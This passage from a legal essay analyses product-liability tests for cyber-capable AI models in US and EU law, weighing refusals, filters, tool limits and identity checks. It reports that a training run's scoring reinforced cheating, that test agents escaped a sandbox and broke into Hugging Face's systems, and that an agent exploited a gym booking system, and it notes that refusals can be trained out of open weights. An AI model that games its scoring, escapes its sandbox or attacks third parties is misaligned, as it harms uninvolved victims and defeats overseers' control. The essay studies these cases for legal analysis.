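An engineer can show where on the loader a stabilising arm should go, but nobody can identify which of a model's parameters should have had different values. Ramakrishnan writes that developers discover the parameters rather than design them.

Herbosch distinguishes a broad and a narrow definition of the product. The broad definition includes both the training process and the parameters it produces, so the choice of data and methods is part of the design. The narrow definition covers only the parameters and the operations that turn an input into an output, so training resembles manufacturing and the data resemble a component.

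The narrow definition seems to protect developers, because a claimant can't propose a better set of several hundred billion numbers. But if training is manufacturing, bad training data might be a manufacturing defect, for which a company is liable however careful it was. Herbosch notes that no established case law treats data this way.

The broad definition better fits the purpose of risk-utility analysis, which is to compare choices the manufacturer could have made, including choices of data and scoring rule. For the OpenAI training run whose scoring reinforced cheating, a claimant could propose a different scoring rule as the alternative design without saying which parameters that rule would have changed.

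What counts as the product also depends on how the developer supplies it. A hosted model combines the parameters with filters, account controls and an interface, all of which can be parts of one design. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may get only the parameters. A safeguard can therefore be a feasible alternative design for a hosted model but impossible for an open-weight release.

### Trained refusals

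Refusals are the easiest safeguard to classify as part of a model's design, because they are part of the parameters in every copy. If a rival model refuses to write exploits for strangers and the defendant's model does not, the claimant can compare the two models much as claimants ordinarily compare two machines.

The effect of refusals is harder to show. One Anthropic model stopped in a real system and another carried on, but a jury cannot derive a percentage from that contrast. The OpenAI intrusion doesn't show how much the normal refusals would have prevented either, since the test copies refused less.

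Refusals also do little against an attacker who has the model's parameters, since further training can remove the refusals. Whether this defeats a claim over an open-weight model depends partly on how hard they are to remove. A developer could argue that the attacker altered the product after it left the developer's hands. The claimant would answer that such alterations are common and foreseeable, and that a reasonable alternative design would have been harder to undo.

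Refusals harm defenders when their requests look the same as attackers' requests. A maintainer may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real and needs urgent repair. If the model refuses to produce one, the maintainer still has the model's description of the flaw but not the proof. Refusing only attacks on systems the user does not own would harm defenders less, provided the model could identify who owns them.

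### Filters on requests and outputs

A filter, or classifier, between the customer and the model is easy to describe as a component of the hosted product. Ramakrishnan gives a harder example, in which a developer runs one general monitoring model on separate machines. The monitor checks the outputs of all the developer's other models but never sends anything back to them. He thinks it would be strained to call this monitor part of a product that customers have bought. The developer's liability for a missed attack could then depend on how it had set up its monitoring, which has little to do with how dangerous the omission was.

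The best evidence about filters also shows that they can block defenders. In July, commercial providers' filters locked out incident responders at Hugging Face, who had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. Fortune (2026) reported that the staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines.

The filters recognised and blocked attack material, as their makers intended. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called the result a stark asymmetry, because the attacker was a leading model with its refusals turned off, while the defenders could not use equivalent commercial models. A developer defending a model without filters would make this episode central to its case.

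The lockout supports a smaller claim than it first appears to, because Hugging Face still finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. The harm was limited to the time spent on the failed attempts and any difference in quality between the models. Switching models also had the advantage that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems. Hugging Face writes that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

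Hugging Face's business is open models, so it had the staff and machines to run one at short notice. Most victims are less well prepared. A hospital or town council in the same position might have nothing to switch to, so a jury should not treat one expert company's loss as typical. A court also cannot tell from a single episode how often filters block legitimate security work or stop crimes. It would need the provider's figures for both.

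### Limits on tools

Most of the harm in the four cases comes from what an agent can do with its tools. A developer could deny it open internet access, restrict it to systems the user has shown to be theirs, or require a person to approve any step the agent cannot reverse. These are design choices in the ordinary sense, like a guard on a saw. Herbosch suggests that designs that help people oversee an agent may be more feasible than designs that try to remove its errors.

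The change could be modest. In the Australian gym case, requiring approval before the agent cancelled another customer's reservation would at least have given its user the chance to say no. But the model's developer may not control this feature, because an agent platform usually decides which tools the model can use and when it has to ask for approval. In Sharkey's view, the model's developer may still be liable for a defective component when someone else builds the finished product. The claimant would have to show that the model itself was defective, for example because it ignored the platform's limits.

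The evidence also shows that limits can fail. OpenAI's sandbox had a way out, and the isolation that Anthropic described to its models did not exist. A claimant who offers a limit as the alternative design therefore has to propose one that would have worked in practice.

Approvals have drawbacks too. Someone who has to confirm every harmless step soon confirms everything, a problem Herbosch discusses as alert fatigue. Approvals also slow defenders down, which matters when the attacker is automated. Defenders also need realistic access, because an agent that can't send traffic across a network can't test that network's defences. A developer could argue, as the loader manufacturer did, that the alternative is a different machine. That argument would be persuasive against a proposal to remove all tools, but much less so against one to confirm that the user owns the target.

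### Identity checks

A developer can also withhold the ability to write exploits until customers prove who they are and why they need it. This restriction is part of the product's design if the software itself gives verified and unverified accounts different abilities, but an employee's decision to approve an application is closer to a decision about whom to sell to.

It would not be hard to prove that limiting access by customer is feasible, because Anthropic did it in the first release of Claude Mythos Preview, whatever its business reasons. It is less certain that such limits are effective, because checking the original account holder does not identify someone who uses illegally resold access.

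An identity check burdens some defenders more than others. A large bank can fill in the forms months before it needs the model, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used code library may have no company to vouch for them, and a company that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday cannot wait a week for approval. Advance approval and an emergency route would reduce the burden, so the reasonable alternative might be a quick identity check. The claimant has to specify which kind of check they propose, because quick and slow checks impose different burdens.

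### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a hosted model can write exploits for any paying customer, and attacks using it cause expected losses of $300 million a year. An identity check would cost $40 million a year to run and cut those losses to $120 million.

The check avoids $180 million in losses a year and costs $40 million to run, so it is worth $140 million a year before counting what defenders lose. Suppose that 10,000 security teams use the feature, and that some would give it up because of the check, each losing protection worth $100,000 a year.

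| Teams that give up | Lost defensive value | Total cost of the check | Attack losses avoided | What the comparison favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $50 million | $90 million | $180 million | Adding the check |
| 1,400 | $140 million | $180 million | $180 million | Neither |
| 2,000 | $200 million | $240 million | $180 million | Leaving it out |

If the safeguard would reduce the model's defensive value by more than $140 million, it would do more harm than good and the developer should win. Below that figure, the claimant has a good argument that omitting the safeguard was a defect, though if its net benefit is very small, the omission might not be enough to make the model "not reasonably safe".

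Comparing totals would hide all this. If the model produced $2 billion a year in benefits, a jury that weighed that against $300 million would clear the developer in every row of the table, including the first.

The result depends on whether defenders and attackers can use other models. If the teams that gave up could turn to another model, as Hugging Face did, each might lose only $20,000, and 7,000 of them would have to leave before the result reversed. If half of the prevented losses happened anyway through an open-weight model, the check would save only $90 million, and the result would reverse once the lost defensive value reached $50 million. A claimant could object that section 2(b) concerns the risks of the defendant's product, so attacks with someone else's model are irrelevant. But it would be odd to count the defenders' substitutes and ignore the attackers'.

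In a real case nobody would know these numbers so exactly, and the burden of proof could decide the outcome. Suppose the experts agreed on everything except the lost defensive value, and the evidence was evenly balanced between a figure just under $140 million and one just over it. The claimant would lose where the claimant has to prove that the alternative was reasonable, but the developer would lose in California, where the developer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

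### Failures of testing, staffing and monitoring

Some of the worst mistakes in the record were not faults in a model. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting a test continue after an alert. Ramakrishnan argues that a jury instruction on design defect is a poor fit for such failures, because it focuses jurors on the finished product rather than on how the company made, tested and guarded it.

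One of his examples is a developer that writes sensible standing instructions for its model but tests it too little, and so releases it with a dangerous tendency nobody noticed. Discussing the cost of "an alternative design" may confuse jurors in this case, because the issue is how much testing the developer should have done. In another example, employees who review accounts by hand miss a customer who is misusing the model, and no change to the model would have helped.

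Design and process can also be hard to separate. Suppose software flags suspicious activity and employees check the flags. How good the software must be and how many employees a careful company needs depend on each other. A negligence claim can cover both the software and the employees' checks, while a design claim covers only the software.

Sharkey is the best-known defender of product liability for AI, and Ramakrishnan quotes her reply to this kind of objection. She argues that a claimant can cite a developer's choices, such as how it cleaned the training data and tested the model, to support a product claim. In her 2024 essay, she also sees an advantage in focusing on the product, because developers' practices are often opaque. Some courts have already held social media platforms responsible for leaving safety features out of their designs. Ramakrishnan accepts that claimants can cite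 developers' choices, but objects that the design framework will sometimes distort the importance of those choices.

Sharkey's reply works when the claimant can describe the different product that better conduct would have produced. If more testing would have revealed a dangerous tendency that the developer knew how to train away, the alternative design is the corrected model. The poor testing then helps to explain why customers did not get that model, whether or not the developer had a separate duty to test. OpenAI's scoring rule fits this pattern, at least for any model it goes on to sell.

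The reply is weaker when the fault lies with a person. A claimant could recast an ignored alert as a missing feature and argue that the system should have suspended the account automatically. But the claimant would then have to justify automatic suspension even though it would cut off legitimate defenders in the middle of an incident. It is much simpler to argue that a trained employee saw the alert and should have acted. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor is even harder to recast this way, because the fault was in what the two companies told each other.

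In many states a claimant can avoid the choice by pleading negligence as well. This is sensible but risky, because a California appeals court held in *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998) that a jury could not find a car's design sound and also find that the company had designed it negligently. A claimant can reduce the risk by basing the negligence claim on monitoring or the decision to release the model, rather than on its design. Ramakrishnan still expects some confusion to carry over, because the same jurors usually hear both claims on the same evidence.

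### Products with no safer design

In the open-weight attack, a claimant may have no good alternative design to propose, because an attacker with a private copy of the model can remove or bypass all the safeguards above. Training a model without hacking skills would also make it worse at reading and repairing software.

The claimant might argue that the developer should have offered the model only through its own servers. A New York court rejected a comparable argument about cigarettes in *Rose v. Brown & Williamson* (2008), which Twerski and Henderson discuss. The plaintiff there had proposed light cigarettes as the safer design, but the court held that they were no substitute for regular ones and that liability would in effect condemn the whole category. An open-weight developer could make the same argument about hosted access, and could cite Hugging Face, which needed a model it could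 run itself.

Comment e to section 2 of the Restatement has a narrow exception under which a court might find a design so manifestly unreasonable that the product is defective even without a safer alternative. The product must be highly dangerous and have very little social value. Twerski and Henderson explain that they added the comment under pressure, hoping to contain the idea by addressing it openly. They found that no court had used it to condemn a category of product in the ten years after publication. A dissenting judge would have considered the exception for bullets designed to open into sharp claws on impact, and in 2006 Iowa's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a trampoline.

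A general cyber-capable model is a poor candidate for the exception. It may be more dangerous than those bullets, but it also finds flaws for defenders, writes ordinary software and does much other work unrelated to security. The exception applies only when a product's benefits are slight, so a court cannot use it to weigh large risks against large benefits. It might fit a model trained and sold only for breaking into other people's systems, with no serious defensive use. But the seller of such a model is likely to be a criminal, and a victim would struggle to identify the seller, let alone collect damages.

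## Tests based on expected safety in the United States and the European Union

Courts can also judge a design by how safe people expect it to be, without weighing its risks against its benefits. A hacking victim's chances of winning then depend on whose expectations count. Courts in many American states use the buyer's expectations, while courts applying EU law use those of the public at large.

### The consumer expectations test

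The American test comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute published in 1965. A seller is liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller took every possible care. Comment i defines "unreasonably dangerous" as more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given what the community generally knows about such a product. A kitchen chair that collapses under its owner fails this test, but a kitchen knife doesn't fail just because it can cut someone, since everyone knows that knives cut. The chair's owner doesn't need an engineer to testify about a better design.

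The Open Casebook teaching text *Products Liability* traces the consumer expectations test to warranty law and the risk-utility test to negligence. A warranty is a seller's promise about the goods, so it made sense to judge a product by what the buyer expected.

Masterman and Viscusi (2020), in *The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects*, counted fifteen states that use only the consumer expectations test, eighteen that use only the risk-utility test, and nine that let a claimant win under either. The count isn't exact, because they put Wisconsin in the first group based on a 2001 case, but the state's legislature has required proof of a safer alternative design since 2011. They also think the consumer expectations test works badly for complex products. Buyers often have no definite belief about a risk when they buy a product, and since nobody expects an accident, a lawyer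 can present almost any accident as a disappointed expectation.

California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), reprinted by Open Casebook, that jurors may use the consumer expectations test only when users' everyday experience is enough to show that a design fell below minimum safety. The plaintiff had badly injured her ankles in a collision. She claimed that defects in her car had let the left front wheel break free, collapse backwards and smash the floor into her feet. General Motors blamed the force of the crash, and expert witnesses argued about the cause at length. The court reasoned that drivers know a car should not explode while idling at a stoplight, but not how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular crash, so her claim needed the risk-utility test. The trial judge had wrongly let jurors apply the consumer expectations test, but the plaintiff kept her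 verdict because the error had probably made no difference.

Under *Soule*, a Californian who claims that a model needed a stricter filter would have to use the risk-utility test, since ordinary users don't know how many attacks a good filter stops. A claimant might not need that test if an agent broke into a computer while doing a harmless task, because anyone can recognise that failure, even in a technically complex product. *Soule* also lets experts testify about what a specialised group of buyers expects, which would matter for a model sold mainly to security firms.

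### Bystanders can sue, but the buyer sets the standard

In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended the right to bring strict liability claims to bystanders. A nearly new station wagon had gone out of control, apparently because its drive shaft came loose, and hit an oncoming car, whose occupants sued the manufacturer. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because they cannot inspect the product or choose a reputable maker as buyers can.

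People can now sue over a product even if they were far from it. In the Supreme Court of Maryland's *Quinn v. General Electric Company* (2026), the claim concerned Jo Ann Allen, who died of cancer after years of washing her husband's dusty work clothes. He had installed asbestos insulation on two General Electric turbines at a power plant she never visited. The company argued that a bystander must be present when and where someone uses the product. The court did not adopt that definition, and held that a household member in her position need not separately prove that the manufacturer owed her a duty.

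The decision helps hacking victims because they, too, are not the product's users. But the holding covers only household members of users in asbestos cases, and the second element of the claim in Maryland still requires that the product was unreasonably dangerous "to the user or consumer". The court therefore expanded who can sue without changing the test for whether a product is unreasonably dangerous.

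A 2003 lawnmower case in the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, shows how a defendant can use that wording. The plaintiff sued over a child's blade injury and argued that a device to stop the mower from reversing with its blades engaged would have made such injuries much less likely. Sears, the defendant, replied that under Utah's test she had to show that the mower was more dangerous than an ordinary user would anticipate. On that argument, a feasible safety device is irrelevant if the driver knows about the danger.

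One answer would be to consult the bystander's own expectations. Aaron Twerski objected in 1983, in a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, that bystanders may "have no expectations whatsoever" about how a product performs. That is less true of software attacks than of turbines, because even people who have never thought about exploit-writing models mostly expect a company to take some precautions before selling strangers the means to break into their computers. That expectation has no clear role under Section 402A.

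### The fertiliser in the Oklahoma City bomb

*Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) shows how the test can work against victims of a crime. On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people and injuring hundreds. The bombers had made it with ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that explodes when mixed with fuel oil and detonated. Victims sued ICI, which they believed had made the ammonium nitrate.

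The trial court's order, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996), from the United States District Court, W.D. Oklahoma, sets out the plaintiffs' allegations. Ammonium nitrate comes in a dense fertiliser grade and a porous explosive grade that absorbs much more oil. The plaintiffs alleged that ICI had sold the explosive grade under a fertiliser label, that a farmers' cooperative in McPherson, Kansas, had resold it, and that one of the bombers had bought it under a false name. They claimed that additives known to the industry would have made the bombing impossible. They also alleged that ICI employees had attended a symposium in the early 1970s at which a speaker pointed out that someone could drive a 20-ton lorry load into a town.

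The plaintiffs therefore had a proposed safer design and some evidence that ICI knew of the danger. The trial court dismissed the case anyway, before any trial, after considering the alleged defect in three ways:

- If the ordinary buyer was someone who wanted explosive-grade material, that buyer expected it to explode.
- If the ordinary buyer was a farmer, as the plaintiffs themselves had pleaded, nothing suggested that the unmixed fertiliser was more dangerous than a farmer would contemplate.
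- If the defect was the false label, it had not caused the bombing, because the complaint alleged that the bombers had tested the material and knew what it was.

The Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 1998. As Ramakrishnan quotes the decision, the plaintiffs could not show that the fertiliser "was less safe than would be expected by a farmer". According to LexPlug's case summary, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*, the court also held that the bombing was an unforeseeable, independent crime that broke the chain of causation. The plaintiffs would therefore have lost even under a more favourable test of defect.

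The reasoning about the farmer extends easily to customer misuse of AI models. A security firm that buys a cyber-capable model expects it to break into computers and would complain if it couldn't. On the trial court's first line of reasoning, the more openly a developer sells hacking ability, the harder it is for a victim to argue that the model is defective. Ramakrishnan calls such results "actively perverse", because the injured person's reasonable expectations should matter instead. He adds that courts have let this focus on consumers affect negligence claims too, notably in cases about guns.

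The decision has limits as a precedent. The judges applied Oklahoma law, under which a design is unreasonably dangerous only if it is less safe than the ordinary consumer expects, as the Tenth Circuit (1999) repeated in a case about a meat blender. In California, the bombing victims could have relied on the additives under the risk-utility test. An AI developer may also have made promises that ICI never did. If it advertises that its model blocks attackers, the ordinary customer presumably expects it to do so, and a victim could argue that the model is less safe than that customer expects.

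### Attempts to repair the test

Masterman and Viscusi would keep the consumer expectations test only where buyers have a specific expectation. A product would be defective if it, or one of its parts, was meant to reduce a particular risk but increased it. An airbag that explodes without a crash would be defective under this test, but cigarettes that cause lung cancer would not, because few people smoke to improve their health. Courts would apply the risk-utility test in all other cases. A jury would need to know only whether buyers expected a risk to rise or fall, not how much danger they expected.

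In an experiment supporting the proposal, people chose among risky products and then set penalties for the manufacturers. After an injury, participants wanted much heavier penalties when a product had done the opposite of its job. Before any injury, though, they were willing to accept the risk of such a defect, as they were with other defects. The experiment is evidence of how buyers feel, but it was not designed to measure how they weigh harm to strangers.

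For cyber-capable models, this test would cover a narrow group of failures. An agent bought to protect a customer's network would fail the test if it opened the network to intruders, but a filter that missed an attack would not, because it made nothing worse. The proposal does not clearly cover an agent that protects its owner but breaks into someone else's system in the process. Intrusions are the risk the owner wanted to reduce, but here the risk increases for somebody else.

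Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) also lets a jury infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. The claimant doesn't have to identify the fault or propose a better design. For example, if a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the dealer, the jury can infer a defect even if nobody has found the broken part. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence.

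The malfunction rule suits cases in which an agent breaks into a system unasked, since the user who assigned the task would say that the agent had gone wrong. A developer might reply that the agent did what it was trained to do, which was to finish the task. A claimant can answer that a product may follow its design exactly and still fail at its obvious purpose. The more serious obstacle is that the harm must be of a kind that "ordinarily" results from a defect. Courts know from long experience that sound brakes don't fail on new cars, but they have no comparable experience with agents. The rule doesn't help claimants when a customer misuses the model, because the model did what the customer asked.

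Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, thinks the Third Restatement's concept of a malfunction fits AI poorly. In a 2026 essay for The ALI Adviser, he explains that the Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer manifestly intended. An airbag is meant to deploy under certain physical conditions, so if it does and the passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. AI developers instead state their safety aims as outcomes, such as "filter harmful content". Every harmful item that gets through is then a malfunction, however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls the resulting strict liability a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

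Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests for help with an attack. The first developer's filter stops 990, and the developer faces strict liability for the other ten as malfunctions. The second developer has no filter, so all 1,000 requests succeed, but none of these failures departed from the developer's intended design. A victim could still claim that leaving out the filter was a design defect, but that is harder to prove than a malfunction.

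Courts could avoid this result by describing the filter's purpose more modestly. A lock is meant to keep burglars out, but few people would say it had malfunctioned because one skilled burglar picked it. Geistfeld prefers to return to section 402A, which he reads as a tort-law warranty against malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. Adequately warned consumers don't expect a safeguard to remove every risk, so a single missed attack would not prove a defect.

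This helps developers that build safeguards, but it raises the same difficulty as *Gaines-Tabb*. A notice that the filter misses some attacks changes what customers expect but does nothing for the people those attacks harm. In *Situating Bystanders Within Strict Products Liability* (2023), Geistfeld argues that bystanders' injuries are no reason to reject the consumer expectations test, and that the Third Restatement is wrong to erase the difference between consumers and bystanders. This suggests that if a warning limits liability because the buyer accepted a known risk, it should not limit claims by bystanders, who did not accept that risk. A court would then need another way to measure the safety owed to bystanders.

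### Article 7 of the Product Liability Directive

EU law already has a test that covers third parties. Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that EU or national law requires. The word "entitled" means that judges decide what safety people may reasonably demand, regardless of what those people actually believed. Under Recital 30, the standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Ramakrishnan cites the 1985 directive, which used nearly the same phrase, as an example of a test based on legitimate safety expectations in general. He thinks American courts could adopt such a test fairly easily but doubts that they want to.

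Judges must consider all the circumstances, and the article lists nine. The first is the product's presentation and characteristics, including its design, labels and instructions. A developer that advertises strong safeguards therefore raises the level of safety that people may expect. But under recital 31, a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. This largely rules out an argument that would help a developer under American law, namely that its customers knew what they were buying.

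The directive also considers a product's reasonably foreseeable use. Recital 31 extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or the behaviour of children. A criminal's attack is easy to foresee but hard to describe as not unreasonable, so a developer would argue that deliberate crime falls outside this factor. The claimant's best reply is that the directive's list of factors is open-ended, and that the public may expect precautions against an obvious crime when a product makes that crime much easier.

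The article's next factor is a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Most current models don't change their parameters while customers use them, although an agent may store notes and gain new tools. Recital 32 is broader than this factor. Under it, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An agent that breaks into a stranger's system on its own comes close to this description. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create liability by themselves, so a court would still have to find that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

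A related factor is the foreseeable effect of other products used with the one at issue. The Australian assistant combined one company's model with an agent platform from elsewhere and interacted with a flawed booking system. The model's developer could hardly argue that its model's use with tools or badly written websites was unforeseeable.

Courts normally judge a product's safety as of the date it reached the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control after that, they use the date its control ends. A developer that hosts a model keeps control for as long as customers use it. If researchers publish a way to defeat the model's filter in March and a criminal uses it in June, the court can consider what people were entitled to expect in June. For an open-weight model, the developer's control over a downloaded copy ends at release.

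Judges also look at relevant safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements, and at any recall or other safety intervention. A recall doesn't prove that a product was defective. If it did, a developer might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model. The needs of the intended users count too, which can favour a developer whose customers are security teams that need working exploits. They can count against a developer that sells an agent to the general public, because those users can't be expected to notice when it starts probing a server.

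The last factor is whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. A defensive security tool is clearly such a product. A filter might also be one if a court treats it as a product or component with its own purpose, and Geistfeld's worry about penalising safeguards would then apply in Europe too. But failure is only one of several circumstances, so a missed attack would not automatically make the filter defective.

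A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant cannot win just by showing that a rival's model refuses more attack requests. The comparison may still be useful evidence. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about airbags that had gone off without a crash. Applying similar wording in the old directive, the court considered whether a safer design was feasible and what it would cost. A European design case can therefore involve much of the same evidence as an American risk-utility case.

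Under the European wording, the farmer's knowledge would no longer decide whether the fertiliser in the Oklahoma City case was defective, and victims could point to the safety that the law requires. EU fertiliser rules limit how much oil high-nitrogen ammonium nitrate may retain and require it to pass a detonation resistance test. A porous, explosive-grade product sold as fertiliser would break those rules. The victims would therefore have a strong case on defect, but they would still have to prove causation.

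### Products that hack and products that get hacked

No comparable rule limits how much help a model may give an attacker. The directive seems to be aimed at the opposite problem, a product whose weak security lets an intruder in. Recital 32 gives the example of a product with a cybersecurity vulnerability, and Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a manufacturer may be liable for failing to provide necessary security updates. In the Australian case, the gym's booking system fits that description much better than the assistant does. A model could meet every requirement for its own security and still be very good at attacking other people's computers.

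Some EU rules do address a product's effects on other systems. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to minimise a product's harmful effects on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. This requirement might cover a model that takes a website offline, but it does not obviously cover one that copies a database without interrupting service. The act focuses on products and the remote processing they depend on, so it may not apply to a model that customers use only as an online service.

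The AI Act is more relevant because Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and recital 110 includes offensive cyber capabilities among those risks. It is unclear whether this counts as safety "required under Union or national law" under Article 7 of the Product Liability Directive. A claimant would argue that a model released without the required precautions lacks the safety the law demands. The developer would argue that Article 55 regulates how a company manages risk and does not set a safety standard for any particular model. Until a court decides, claimants would be wise to rely mainly on the safety the public is entitled to expect.

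The distinction between hacking and being hacked is also less clear for models than for routers. An attacker who tricks a model into doing something it would normally refuse has, in a sense, broken into the product first. A claimant could call that weakness a cybersecurity vulnerability and rely on the part of the directive written for hacked products, even though the damage happens elsewhere. This argument would not work against a model with no safeguards, because the attacker would have nothing to break through. To cover such a model, a court would have to hold that having no protection is at least as bad as having weak protection, which seems right but is not in the directive's text.

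### The four cases under both standards

The table covers only whether each model is defective, on the assumption that it is a product and that the developer has distributed it. For the internal test, the hypothetical is that the developer supplied the version with reduced safeguards to outside security testers.

| Case | Consumer expectations test | Article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer misuse | Probably not defective, unless the developer had promised safeguards that failed. | Arguable. The public may expect precautions, but the misuse was criminal. |
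| The user's agent | Probably defective. | Probably defective. |
| The internal test | Arguable. Testers expect attacks, but not on outsiders. | Arguable, and somewhat stronger, because outsiders' safety counts directly. |
| The open-weight attack | Probably not defective. | Doubtful, but possible if the release had no serious protection. |

The American and European standards lead to the same result for an agent acting for a user, because the buyer and the stranger expect the same thing. Someone who asks an assistant for a place in a fitness class doesn't expect it to exploit a flaw in the booking system, and neither does the person who loses a place. American jurors could probably reach that conclusion without expert testimony, as *Soule* requires. The developer's best argument would be that people who use agents know that agents are unpredictable. In the United States, that argument becomes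 stronger as more stories about runaway agents appear, because common knowledge lowers what the ordinary consumer expects. The same stories don't help the developer in Europe, because the test there is the safety people are entitled to expect, and bad publicity doesn't reduce that.

In the internal test, whether the model met the buyer's expectations depends on how far it strayed. Professional testers who order a model to attack a practice target expect it to attack that target. They don't expect it to break into another company's systems, and an expert could tell the jury this. Under either standard, though, the developer could blame the faulty sandbox and argue that the model was safe in the setting for which it was supplied.

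The choice of standard matters most when a customer misuses the model. A criminal and an honest security firm with the same subscription both get the tool they expected. A court that follows *Gaines-Tabb* can reject the claim on that basis. A European court must also consider what the victim was entitled to expect, which makes it relevant that the model lacked a filter, that the identity check was weak, or that the developer had not fixed a known way around the safeguards.

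The gap is narrower for an attack that uses an open-weight model. A claimant in a state like Maryland must also show that the product reached the consumer without substantial change, and an attacker who removes the refusals has changed it substantially. Article 7 has no such requirement, but a court applying it would judge a downloaded copy as of the model's release. The claimant would have to show that the public was entitled to expect safeguards that were harder to remove at that time, when perhaps no developer knew how to build them.

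## Causation and proof when a criminal, a user or the model itself does the hacking

A claimant who has shown that a model was defective must still prove that the defect caused the harm. This is usually easy when a ladder breaks, because the broken ladder is there to examine, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know whether the attacker used a model, or which one. Even if the victim finds out, the developer can argue that a safer model would not have prevented the attack, or that only the criminal should be liable.

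### Was this model used?

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, which can record the account, the time, the customer's instructions and any commands an agent issues. If those commands match entries in the victim's logs, that is strong evidence that the model was involved in the attack. Illegal resale of access only slightly weakens this evidence, because the records still show which model was used, even when they list the wrong customer.

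But the developer holds these records, and the victim may not know to ask for them. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in until OpenAI came forward, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing.

Even a state government can struggle to get this information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI". A private claimant can demand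 documents through discovery, the American procedure for obtaining an opponent's evidence, but first needs enough facts to file a credible complaint against someone.

With an open-weight model, the only log may be on the attacker's computer. Ramakrishnan points out that victims will often find it harder to prove that an attacker used a particular open model than a hosted one, which gives developers a perverse reason to prefer the riskier kind of release. Evidence of which model was used might still emerge if the police seize the attacker's machine or the attacker leaves a control panel exposed, as many ARTEX users did. Otherwise the victim has only the commands that reached its servers, which several models could have written.

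Courts have sometimes helped claimants who cannot identify the manufacturer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but could not tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover from companies that together had a substantial share of the market, with each company paying in proportion to its share.

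Market-share liability suits open-weight models poorly. The companies in *Sindell* had all made the same drug, so every pill carried the same risk, whereas models differ in ability and safeguards. Nobody knows what share of criminal use each model accounts for either. Without a special rule, a claimant who has narrowed the search to three equally likely models, each from a different developer, loses against all three developers because the chance that a given developer supplied the model is only one in three.

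### Would a safer design have prevented the harm?

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defect, and the claimant must show that the answer is more likely no than yes. When a safeguard would stop some attacks but not others, and a victim has no evidence about the particular attack, the chance that the safeguard would have helped is

(expected loss without the safeguard − expected loss with it) ÷ expected loss without it

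assuming that all the attacks cause similar losses. The earlier worked example imagined an identity check that would cut annual losses from $300 million to $120 million. The check would prevent 60% of the losses, so an average victim could show that it would probably have helped.

Now suppose that half of the attackers stopped by the check switch to an open-weight model and succeed anyway. The check then prevents only $90 million in losses, or 30%. Because it costs $40 million to run, it could still be worth adding, and a court could find the design defective without it. But an average victim could not prove causation, because the attack would probably have succeeded even with the check. Some American courts apply a similar threshold to drugs and chemicals, asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease.

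Evidence about the particular attack can change the result. The logs may show that the attacker signed up with a false identity that a basic check would have caught, or tried and failed to write the exploit with another model. The reversed burden of proof in *Barker* doesn't help the claimant prove causation, because it applies only after the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury.

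Claims about poor testing are harder to prove because they involve more steps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that proper tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, a 70% chance that the developer would then have added a filter, and an 80% chance that the filter would have stopped this attacker. If each figure assumes that the previous step happened, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%, even though each step is likely. A claimant who proves that the developer should have tested more has therefore not proved that testing would probably have stopped the attack.

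A design claim avoids the first two steps because the claimant compares the model with a safer version and does not have to show how the developer would have come to build that version. This gives design claims an advantage over negligence claims about testing, although some negligence claims also have short causal chains. For example, if OpenAI had stopped its cyber tests on 27 June and not resumed them, the agents in those tests would not have been inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

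### Weil's argument and the relaxed rules of proof

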